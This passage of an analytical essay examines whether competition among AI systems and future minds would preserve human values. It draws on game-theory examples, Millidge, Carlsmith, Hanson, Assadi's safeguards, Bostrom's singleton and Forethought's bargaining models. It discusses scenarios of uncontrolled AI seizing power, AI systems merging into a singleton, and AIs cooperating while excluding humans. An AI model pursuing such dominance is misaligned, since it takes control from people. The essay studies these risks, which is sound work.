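Developers have also called for a joint slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development. We would expect companies to support a slowdown if they were in a negative-sum trap and disliked it, but a leading company might also support one to protect its lead. The only proposal Anthropic committed to carrying out alone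 was the use of evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match. Evaluators may make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

These events cover less than a year and involve a handful of companies whose human leaders can still order a pause. We can learn little from them about a world in which thousands of companies have delegated most decisions and nobody remembers how to run them without AI. OpenAI's pauses also followed misbehaviour by its systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are worried about systems that do their jobs well. Better evidence would come from companies that have had no incidents and whose systems rarely make mistakes. If they kept paying for human checks for many years while their rivals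 saved money by dropping them, the pressure to delegate would look weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

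## When competition protects or produces what people value

Competition can produce at least some of what people value. People got their capacity for love, loyalty and fairness from evolution, which is a form of competition, and competition among AI systems might also produce things people value. This counts against the pessimistic argument, which depends on the claim that when rivals compete hard enough, the traits that bring power are no longer good ones.

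The AI researcher Beren Millidge explored this possibility in *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He imagines a world of perhaps trillions of AI systems, none of which can dominate the rest. Alexander feared that competition in such a world would eliminate every value except the drive to gain resources and multiply. Millidge thinks this is far from certain, because human values arose from similar competition.

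### Where human values came from

In Millidge's account, the basic social drives all helped animals survive. An animal with friends gets help when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity lead it to explore and learn. Anger makes it punish cheats, and envy makes it resent large differences in power, which makes it harder for one member of a group to dominate the rest. Human societies built on these drives by teaching children ideas such as duty, honour and justice, which helped large numbers of strangers work together. Later generations refined these ideas into philosophies such as utilitarianism.

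Many other mammals show affection and play, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Millidge takes this as a sign that a society of AI systems might arrive at similar values. One commenter disagreed, arguing that evolution could have solved the same problems with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. AI systems might then have something that serves the same function as friendship but doesn't much resemble it.

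### How a strategy can lose its advantage by spreading

Millidge replies that competition in nature rarely makes all the survivors the same, as it does in Alexander's story about the rats. Plankton compete ferociously in an ocean that offers few distinct places to live, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that no organism can be good at everything, because energy used for speed can't also be used for armour. Another is that a successful species creates opportunities for others, including those that evolve to exploit its weaknesses. The general pattern is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's advantage changes as it becomes more common.

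Suppose animals meet in pairs over food worth 10 units. Two sharers split it, while a grabber takes everything from a sharer. Two grabbers fight, and one gets the food, but they lose 20 units in total to injuries, so each ends up 5 units worse off on average. Biologists call this the hawk–dove game.

| Grabbers' share of the population | Average gain for a grabber | Average gain for a sharer |
|---|---|---|
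| 10% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | −3.5 | 0.5 |

When grabbers are rare, they do nearly twice as well as sharers, so they spread. As they spread, they meet one another more often, and their advantage disappears once they make up half the population. Beyond that point sharers do better, so the population settles at half and half. The selection equation gave a different result because the gap between two groups' growth rates was fixed in it, however large one group became.

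The sharers survive here without any law or agreement, but the average animal gains only 2.5 units, compared with 5 if nobody grabbed. The sharers' survival depends on fights causing serious injuries. If injuries took away 6 units in total instead of 20, two grabbers would gain 2 each on average, grabbing would gain more than sharing however common it was, and the sharers would die out.

Millidge compares frequency-dependent selection to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who is taking over. If someone builds a paperclip maximiser, every AI system with other goals has a reason to help stop it. This works as long as the leader is not more powerful than all its rivals combined.

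*Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives further reasons to expect variety. According to a summary in *Moloch and multi-level selection*, he argues that real competition is never perfect and that changing conditions leave no permanently best strategy for everyone to adopt. The second reason may matter less in the far future if technology eventually stops changing. Variety also doesn't guarantee value, since an ocean can contain thousands of species of plankton without any of them having a good life.

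### How cooperation evolves

Competition can also reward cooperation directly. Suppose two traders meet ten times. At each meeting, each gains 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Some traders always cheat. Others play tit-for-tat, which means they are honest at the first meeting and then copy what their partner did last time.

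Two cheats who trade with each other end up with 10 each, and two reciprocators end up with 30 each. When a cheat trades with a reciprocator, the cheat gets 14 and the reciprocator 9. A lone reciprocator among cheats does slightly worse than they do. But if traders meet at random, reciprocators do better on average once they make up more than about 6 per cent of the population. Their advantage then grows as they spread, whereas the grabbers' advantage shrank.

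If the traders met only once, each would always do better by cheating. The same can be true if both know which meeting is the last, because neither can punish the other afterwards. Millidge points out that AI systems might have no foreseeable last meeting. He recommends a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, because two traders using the strict version can retaliate against each other indefinitely after a single mistake. Like repeated meetings, reputation discourages cheating, because a trader who cheats a stranger may lose other customers who hear about it.

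A little goodwill can help too. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are, say, 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. That much goodwill wouldn't have saved Alexander's fish farmers. An owner who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other farms $999. If the owner counts each dollar the others lose as 5 cents, switching off still looks $249 better. The owner would keep the filter on only if they counted each of those dollars as about 30 cents or more.

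Cooperation can also spread because cooperative groups grow faster. Suppose two villages have 100 people each. The first has 80 helpers and 20 cheats, and the second has 20 helpers and 80 cheats. In the first village, helpers have an average of 2 children each and cheats have 2.2. In the second, where people get less help, helpers have 1 and cheats have 1.2. Cheats have more children than helpers in both villages, but helpers make up 180 of the 320 people in the next generation, or 56 per cent, up from half.

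This gain won't last by itself, because the helpers' share has fallen within each village. Cheats will eventually take over unless the villagers punish them or helpers keep finding ways to live together. Competition between groups can also reward cruelty to outsiders, since a village can grow by robbing its neighbours.

Sharing is easier when extra resources bring diminishing benefits. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) gives the example of a forager with plenty of food who shares it with another who would otherwise starve. Later their luck reverses, and the second forager saves the first. A forager who never shares has nobody to save her when she can't find food.

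Vallstrom predicts that people will cooperate more as they get richer, and that evolving AI systems will face the same pressure to cooperate. The experiments he cites have mixed results. In one, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in games where one player decides how to divide a sum of money, that player gives away a smaller share as the sum grows, and in some experiments people were more willing to lie when they had more to gain.

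Whether returns diminish also depends on what someone wants. A person may get little from a tenth house, but a paperclip maximiser values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, so it never has a surplus it would hardly miss. It might still trade, but it has less reason to be generous.

### Whether AI systems would meet the conditions

Millidge names six conditions that helped to produce cooperative values in humans, and considers how AI systems might differ. He doesn't claim that competition always produces such values.

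| Condition | How it helped | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions could restrain any one member | One system could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides could benefit from a deal | Systems that each want only one thing would have less to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | People developed values that discourage it | Systems might read one another's minds, which would make cheating nearly impossible |
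| Memory and reputation | Cheats lost future partners | Systems might never forget a betrayal |
| Good communication | People could plan together and settle disputes | Systems could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" saved effort | Systems might work out exactly when stealing pays |

Several of these differences would make AI systems better than people at cooperating, but the systems could cooperate without having anything like human values. They wouldn't need to be trustworthy if cheating were impossible, and Millidge thinks this might be a good thing. Systems with enough computing power might also keep their promises only because they had calculated that they would gain nothing by breaking them.

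A commenter argued that this problem doesn't require extraordinary computing power. Ordinary people follow thousands of habits because they are useful and drop them when they aren't, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar. An ally who cooperates out of habit may therefore betray you soon after the habit stops being useful. The commenter cared about friendship that people value for its own sake, and doubted that competition would preserve it among minds clever enough to imitate it whenever doing so helped them.

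AI systems might also go beyond cooperating and merge. Millidge argues that empires stop growing partly because generals want to be emperors and tax collectors keep the taxes. An AI ruler could avoid these problems by sending out copies of itself. Competition might then end in a singleton, a single enormous mind. He hopes its values would be fairly good, because other minds would join only if it offered something they could all support. But a commenter pointed out that a mind devoted to paperclips could absorb a staple maximiser with 1 per cent of the bargaining power by agreeing to care 1 per cent about staples. Merging on these terms would give weight to whatever powerful minds wanted, good or bad.

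### People with nothing to offer

Hendrycks doubts that far more capable machines would need people's favours, and that doubt applies here too. AI systems might be fair to one another and still have no reason to be fair to people. Another commenter observed that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that what humans have done to other creatures "is not encouraging".

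Humans sometimes care for those who can't repay them. Many people feed stray cats or give money to strangers abroad, probably because they feel sympathy for those in need without first calculating what they'll get in return. But minds with a different history might not feel the same sympathy.

Millidge largely accepted these objections in a reply that appears to be his. He wrote that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so systematically, and that cooperation among AI systems needn't include humans. In the talk, he suggested making as many AI systems as possible care about people, even if their values differed in other ways, so that those systems would form the strongest coalition. He also hoped that brain implants would let people take part directly in an AI society.

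The case for cooperation is much stronger if people still control the AI systems, because each owner has something to offer the others, but it doesn't cover people who own nothing. A single ruler needs anyone's cooperation even less, which is why Millidge thinks alignment matters most in a world with one dominant AI system.

### What markets reward

A bakery gets customers by baking bread that people want, and it loses them if a rival bakes better bread. Someone in Carlsmith's audience asked why he didn't expect AI to develop the same way, since AI will also have to attract buyers.

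Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy people's preferences in proportion to the money they have. Suppose a seller has one tank of water. A rich man will pay $1,000 for it to fill his swimming pool, while fifty families who need drinking water can afford only $10 each. The seller earns twice as much by selling to the rich man. More sellers might bring the price down enough for the families to buy water too, but only if the families could afford the cost of supplying it.

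Carlsmith also imagined a market in which all the buyers were unconscious AI systems, one wanting staples and another paperclips. They could make excellent trades, build new factories, and get exactly what they wanted. People who think that satisfying any preference is good might approve of this market, but those who care about conscious beings would find little of value in it.

The market argument gives good reason to expect competition to serve people while they have most of the money, but not to expect that they will keep it. Even now, markets protect only what paying customers want. Hens can't buy larger cages themselves, for example, so the market provides them only if shoppers will pay more for the eggs.

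### Why a mind with one fixed goal might lose

Christiano's case for patience depends on AI systems being able to pass on their values exactly. The opposing view is that competition would keep changing values indefinitely, because copying them exactly takes a lot of resources.

An owner who spent 1 per cent of her fortune each year checking her managers' aims fell far behind one who didn't. Keeping successors faithful can require much more than checking. A mind that insists on perfectly faithful successors has to avoid promising new designs until it understands them, and be careful about sending copies of itself to distant places in case they turn against it. Less cautious parents can do very well. Britain lost its American colonies, but they spread its language and many of its ideas.

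Suppose a mind with a fixed goal grows at only 3 per cent a year because it tests every new design thoroughly. A careless rival grows at 5 per cent, although its successors resemble it a little less each year. If the two start with equal resources, the rival's successors will own more than 200 million times as much as the mind with the fixed goal after 1,000 years. That mind loses the competition even if few of the successors want what the original rival wanted.

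A lineage can also take too little care to preserve its traits. If a mind's successors had nothing in common with it, they would lose whatever had made it successful. Selection should therefore favour moderate faithfulness between generations, probably less at a frontier, where rapid expansion brings larger rewards and unfamiliar conditions make successors harder to test.

On this view, a universe full of paperclips becomes less likely, because a paperclip maximiser can't let its successors lose interest in paperclips. But an AI system that plans to gather resources now and give them to humans later would lose for the same reason, since its goal is also fixed. People who accept the argument therefore suggest creating AI systems whose flourishing we would welcome, much as parents hope their children will live well without copying them exactly. One proponent guesses that a future run by minds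 of unknown character would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled.

The argument depends on how much preserving a goal slows a mind's growth. If computers can preserve a goal by comparing redundant copies, as Shulman expects, a mind with a fixed goal might grow almost as fast as its rivals, and their lead might stay small for a very long time. The mind would lose more clearly if it had to keep redesigning itself in ways that nobody could check.

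### When there is too little competition

Hanson thinks competition has a much better record than Alexander acknowledges. *Earth A Status Report*, his reply to *Meditations on Moloch*, points out that life on Earth has been competing for four billion years without destroying all value. He thinks that animals with brains have, on average, had lives worth living. That is hard to establish, since many wild animals die soon after birth. Bostrom's warning about trusting a lucky record also applies here.

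Hanson also accepts that competition will keep changing people's values, but this doesn't frighten him much. If our descendants communicated mostly in writing, for instance, they might lose interest in music and enjoy other arts instead. He is more afraid of a single global system, which might decay, destroy itself or stop civilisation from expanding, with no rival to replace it.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that competition between cultures is already too weak. He compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver steers quickly enough for its speed and the bends ahead. He thinks cultures stay healthy when there are many of them and the less successful ones die out faster than conditions change or norms drift.

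Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Conditions changed slowly, and war, famine or disease often destroyed a culture that had adopted harmful norms. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and Hanson thinks a few hundred national cultures have largely merged into one that elites share everywhere. Cultures rarely die now, and although businesses still compete and improve, norms that everyone has to share can drift in harmful directions with nothing to correct them.

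*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* quotes Hanson as saying in a 2024 talk that he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem". His main example is falling birth rates, which he expects will eventually shrink the world's population and economy and nearly halt innovation. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every 20 years, would then inherit the world. A group of 2 million that kept up this rate would pass 8 billion in 240 years, though it would have to keep nearly all its children in the faith.

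Falling birth rates are weak evidence for the whole theory, since contraception and the cost of raising children could also explain them. A bigger problem is that Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean bad at lasting and spreading, not bad for people. He suggests that weaker selection is letting people return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war and domination, which many people would call progress. If he is right about the cause, these changes support the pessimists' view that some things people value flourish when competition eases.

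Hanson answers that a culture that dies out can't protect anything, so people who value leisure or democracy need a way of life that lasts. This is a fair reply, but his remedies are harsh. He says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help but would do severe harm, and that splitting the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation. He has also suggested letting capitalism run more of society, for example by having investors pay parents to raise profitable children. AI systems would add to the pressure on cultures only if they were free to develop cultures of their own.

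Competition might also save people from persistent mistakes. In a discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant guessed that people would lose about 10 per cent of the future's potential value through fairly easy errors of judgement, and that competition might prevent half of that loss. They guessed that another 10 per cent would be lost through harder errors, most of which competition wouldn't prevent. These rough guesses suggest that the benefit is fairly modest.

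### What a world of locust-like agents might contain

Hanson predicts that if competition continues, our descendants will come to value reproduction directly, which would make them close to Carlsmith's locust-like agents. Carlsmith thinks many people may be too pessimistic in assuming that a world ruled by such agents would contain nothing of value, or a great deal of suffering.

Knowledge seems the most likely good to survive. Agents that want to expand indefinitely have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would keep learning and becoming more intelligent. Variety might survive as well, because rivals who had to keep adapting to one another might produce something more like a changing ecosystem than a repetitive universe of paperclips. Carlsmith treats consciousness as an open question.

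Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, though locust-like agents would still want things and might feel pleasure when they got them. Beauty is also doubtful. People admire a gazelle, whose shape evolved under competition, and some take this as a sign that whatever works well is beautiful. Carlsmith replies that missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only "okay".

Cooperation could survive because it is useful, but the love and concern that people associate with it might not. Carlsmith notes that even if people benefit from being nice to others, they often aren't nice to the weak. He also expects a competitive world to have wars. He compares it to nature today, which has good and bad sides and which some people think is bad overall.

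Someone in the audience suggested that a locust-like world might contain good things that no human has thought of. Carlsmith thought this possible but didn't want to count on it, because anything very specific is unlikely to appear by accident. His general reason for caution is similar. Two things that usually go together, such as intelligence and joy, can separate under strong pressure for only one of them. Competition between locust-like agents would favor power, so joy would survive only if it was extremely hard to separate from power.

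Carlsmith thinks it is plausible enough that totally unconstrained competition would be "really, really bad" that people shouldn't simply allow it, though he doesn't claim to know that it would be. He thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents, even though imposing that restraint carries serious risks.

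## What could end the competition, and whether early control still matters

Any one of Assadi's three safeguards (a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage) could prevent an evolutionary future, but none is certain to do so. For example, a world government might let competition continue.

### World government

A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force, so it could ban practices that help people win but that almost nobody wants. In the arms race example above, it could fine any state that spent 20 units on arms. If the fine were more than 15 units, each state would do better by spending 5, whatever the other did.

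No state has ever ruled the whole world, so the precedents are only partial. Assadi describes a long trend towards larger units, from foraging bands to cities, empires and a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers, but he also points out that many rivals have competed throughout history. Today's global institutions generally can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds trying to build nuclear weapons. If governments let such bodies enforce their own decisions, the result would be a world government.

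A world government could also come from a movement nobody expects. Someone in 600 AD who wondered which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Byzantine and Persian empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 to 15 per cent of world output. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 per cent. This seems too high, because Britain's output grew by a factor of about 17 relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about three quarters of the total. Reaching 95 per cent would require relative growth by a factor of more than 100.

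Wealth might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. But if only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

A world government would also have to last. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a government that lasted a million years would cover only a thousandth of that time.

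### Coordination among many powers

Rivals sometimes restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. On a larger scale, governments agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

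Agreements about military power are harder to reach than agreements about fishing, where fishers can see a boat in the wrong place, or about CFCs, which manufacturers could replace at a tolerable cost. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. Assadi uses two of Fearon's answers, private information and commitment problems.

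Suppose two states dispute land worth 100 units, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whoever won. State A knows it has a 75 per cent chance of winning all the land, so it expects 65 from fighting and won't accept less. State B thinks the chances are even, so it expects 40 from fighting and will give up at most 60. They fight, although a split of 75 to 25 would have left each of them 10 units better off than war. A can't convince B just by saying how strong it is, because a weak state would make the same claim. Proving it might also weaken A. For instance, if the United States proved that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, it might help an enemy prevent that retaliation.

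New technology might make such proofs safer. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. A state might one day use them to show that enough of its missiles would survive an attack without revealing where they are. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader was willing to fight, and AI decision makers might be able to let others inspect their intentions. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

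The second problem can cause a war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose they agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and they consider dividing the land 60 to 40. The extra land would raise A's chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent. A could then demand 90 units, because B would expect only 10 from fighting. Even if A sincerely promised to make no further demands, nobody could hold it to the promise. B can foresee this, so it prefers to fight now, while it still expects 30.

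States could make their promises more binding by depositing money that they lose if they cheat, an idea that Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties. In the earlier arms race example, a state that cheats gains 15 extra units in the first year, so a deposit of more than 15 would remove the temptation. The deposit would have to be much larger if cheating could win everything, and a state that conquered the world could probably take its deposit back.

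Rivals might also build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce an agreement whatever either side later wants. Each side would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with them. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, had entrants write software that inspectors would trust to tell whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material, so a country could have received disarmament credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

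Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because systems that resemble today's neural networks may understand their own code little better than people understand their brains. An agreement to slow AI development, of the kind some company leaders called for in September 2026, would face both of Fearon's problems. Companies may hide how far ahead they are, and whoever gained a decisive lead could break the agreement.

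AI advisers might still prevent some conflicts caused by misjudgement. Assadi suggests that Germany, Austria and Russia might not have gone to war in 1914 if their leaders had understood they were starting a total war.

Rivals would also find it easier to coordinate if their goals were more similar. If extra wealth brings diminishing benefits, people may become less willing to risk a war as they get richer, though their wealth also makes them a more tempting target.

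### Defences strong enough to ignore rivals

If territory were easy enough to hold, a community could keep its inefficient customs without anyone's permission. Assadi's precedent is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live by hunting and gathering. Farmers displaced foragers across the major continents, but for thousands of years they couldn't reach the most isolated islands. However, a defensive advantage keeps competition out only as long as it lasts. The ocean protected the islanders until ships improved, and distance protected Japan until Perry's steamships arrived.

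The expansion of the universe might eventually end competition between distant communities, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, a community could compete first and live by its own values afterwards, provided it still held them. Even then, competition could continue inside its borders.

### Putting a number on it

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

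P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't recommend particular numbers. Suppose someone puts the chance of no lasting world government at 0.7, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 0.7, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both have failed at 0.5. The bound is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245, or about one in four. This assumes that civilisation survives and uncontrolled AI doesn't seize power first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that either assumption fails, the figure falls to about 0.2.

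The probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Someone equally confident in each safeguard would have to be nearly 80 per cent sure of each one, even assuming the earlier ones had failed, to get the bound below 1 per cent. This supports Assadi's main claim that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without very confident beliefs about how the world will develop.

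The figure of 0.245 is the chance of an unchosen future, which is not necessarily bad. If half of unchosen futures were bad, the chance of a bad future from this source would be about 12 per cent. The figure also leaves out bad futures that a world government might choose.

The calculation assumes that competition will prevail if all three safeguards are missing. Assadi offers the bound to people who accept this assumption, but there are reasons to doubt the assumption. Weak coordination and moderate defences might together stop competition from prevailing, even if neither could alone. Technology might keep changing too quickly for any one practice to take over. Competition might also push the world in a direction that people would have chosen anyway, as it arguably did with Britain's electricity grid. If competition prevails only 60 per cent of the time when all three safeguards are missing,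 this route contributes about 0.15 instead of 0.245.

Someone could defend the assumption by defining "strong" coordination as coordination strong enough to stop competition from deciding the outcome. The assumption would then be almost true by definition, but the probabilities would be much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how strong coordination would have to be to last a million years.

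### Bostrom's case for a single power

Bostrom thinks that if competition would otherwise eliminate the kinds of life people value, only a singleton could prevent it. He considers two ways to protect "eudaemonic agents", his term for minds that stay conscious and keep doing things worthwhile in themselves.

One way to end the competition is to stop rival kinds of mind from appearing. But uploads would keep changing in unpredictable ways even if every copy were exact. To prevent all dangerous changes, a society might have to ban experiments and stay the same forever. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it would be bad in itself. It would also come too late, because some people already have the preferences it is meant to prevent.

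Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards. Suppose a mind that takes time for friendship produces 90 units and one that only works produces 100. If there are equal numbers of each, taking 5 units from each mind that only works and giving them to the others leaves every mind with 95. Purely productive minds could still do useful work, and he would allow them as long as they didn't reduce the total resources available to the others. He would ban only the most dangerous kinds.

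A single country with such a policy would lose ground to its rivals, like the country that subsidised music and leisure, but a singleton can accept the lost output because it has no outside rivals.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody created a singleton and the two kinds of mind fought over resources. The sides probably wouldn't divide neatly by kind. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning coalition, and they would be safe afterwards if its members could bind themselves permanently. But that coalition would itself be a singleton, so he argues that it would be better to create one directly and avoid the war.

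A singleton could be a government, an alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that people enforced. Its role could be quite limited. It might have little effect on daily life, and could allow experiments as long as it was able to step in later. Bostrom suggests that it could keep control of distant colonies by giving every settler a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on, and by delaying settlement until the technology for this is reliable.

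His argument counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so it already covers the strongest kind of coordination. It covers defence less fully. A country that nobody could invade might keep its customs even if its rivals outproduced it, although it would still lose any race for unclaimed resources. So a singleton isn't strictly the only way to protect good values, but without one they might survive only in a small part of the universe.

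### What a single power could get wrong

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could increase other risks, such as a permanent global tyranny, and he treats it as a separate question whether anyone should promote one now. In an essay that Assadi quotes, Caplan explains why such a tyranny might last. Its subjects would have no free country to compare it with or escape to, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, since it is easier for rulers to "Avoid all change" than to work out which changes are safe.

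Even well-meaning rulers could make a mistake that nobody could correct. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even a ruler with superintelligent advisers would not have a good chance of working out what makes the future good and then pursuing it, though a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a dictator would. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that most people wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, two people who reflect for a long time have little reason to reach the same conclusions. People may agree today partly because they have reflected so little, just as two people who walk from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

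Great wealth might make rulers more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their $16 trillion, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income.

Carlsmith asks separately whether competition can be limited and whether it should be. Limiting it might require governments to ban some kinds of mind and restrict reproduction, space settlement or new technology. They would also have to prevent selection inside the system without stopping people from learning and changing. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. He also warns that people who ask for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get something much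 worse.

Whether trying to limit competition is worth the risk depends on how bad unrestricted competition would be and what the attempt would probably produce. Suppose the best controlled future is worth 90, unrestricted competition is worth 40 and tyranny is worth nothing. If the attempt always leads to either the best controlled future or tyranny, it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 44 per cent. If unrestricted competition is worth only 10, a chance above 11 per cent is enough. Nobody knows the real values, so people can reasonably disagree about a singleton even if they accept Bostrom's whole account of competition.

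One of Carlsmith's questioners observed that his preferred mixture of freedom and targeted limits sounded much like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a fuller case for that approach. It argues that markets can keep allocating goods and encouraging innovation in the far future, while democratic institutions provide public goods, redistribute peacefully and correct errors. It recommends adapting these institutions instead of inventing radical new ones. It also criticises the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. The paper argues that this sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice, presumably because someone would have to stop people from acting in the meantime.

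Liberal institutions do correct errors, but they have done so under governments that needed their citizens and competed with other governments. A liberal world government would have no other governments to compete with, and AI could make it need its citizens much less.

### What divided powers could achieve by bargaining

People who disagree about what is good might still get most of what they want by trading. Forethought imagines a large group that wants a pleasant, fairly ordinary human society and a small group that wants as much happiness as possible. The large group could take the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy, and each would consider the result close to the best possible. Two groups might also share the same resources. If one values happiness and the other wisdom, they could create people who are both happy and wise.

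Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because a temple reserved for one god cannot also be used to honour the other.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he agrees, he has less to spend on anything good. Even a few such threats could ruin an otherwise good future. If the world used 2 per cent of its resources to carry out threats, and each unit of those resources did 49 times as much harm as a unit used normally did good, the harm would cancel out the good done by the other 98 per cent. Forethought isn't sure that rivals would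 agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

The prospect of trade still made William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, more hopeful. He had previously thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. The essay also lists developments that would prevent these gains, including the concentration of power and an evolutionary future. Competition could change the bargainers' values before they made a deal, so bargaining is not a complete answer to competition.

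Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how much the distribution of power could matter. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, though each person may care too little to pay for it alone. The paper imagines a world with $100 trillion in which everyone wants basic goods for themselves and private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves, and also slightly values creating new civilisations full of flourishing people.

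| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Flourishing civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this model, a person gets 0.025 units of satisfaction from a dollar spent on a private project and only 5 trillionths of a unit from a dollar spent on the flourishing civilisations, so nobody acting alone would fund the civilisations. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute a dollar whenever one of them does, the civilisations receive $10 billion and each person gets 0.05 units of satisfaction, twice as much as from the private project. The agreement leaves everyone better off by their own standards.

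With these numbers, the deal needs at least 5 billion people. If a thousand rulers with the same tastes divided the world among themselves, they would spend nothing on the civilisations, even if they cooperated perfectly. The paper suggests that in reality people might value their private projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, so fewer people might be enough.

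Cooperation on shared goods is still difficult, because each person would rather keep their money while everyone else pays. The authors expected that AI would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, but found such contracts surprisingly hard to design. Someone could even alter their own preferences so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute. The authors therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. A dictator would fail to provide those goods, and so might millions of independent communities that had no way to make one another pay. This supports a democratic singleton much more than singletons in general.

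One exception is a ruler who believes the universe contains huge numbers of minds that make decisions in similar ways. If the ruler chooses the shared good, that choice is evidence that many of those minds will choose it too, even though they can never communicate. A dictator who accepted this reasoning might devote resources to flourishing civilisations without help from anyone else on Earth. But this reasoning depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on minds that nobody has observed.

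The model also depends on tastes that future people may not have. Forethought notes that people today often behave as if they spent a fixed share of their money on each kind of good, whatever its price. If future people did the same, they wouldn't spend more on the shared good when it became cheaper. People might also agree on something worthless or cruel.

### Whether the first to hold power decides the outcome

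If one power could make its values permanent, the first singleton's character would matter more than anything that happened afterwards. Lock-in means fixing a society's values or institutions for a very long time. *What is lock-in?*, an online survey of definitions, includes one from the physicist Jess Riedel, who says values are locked in if a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) has values that don't change.

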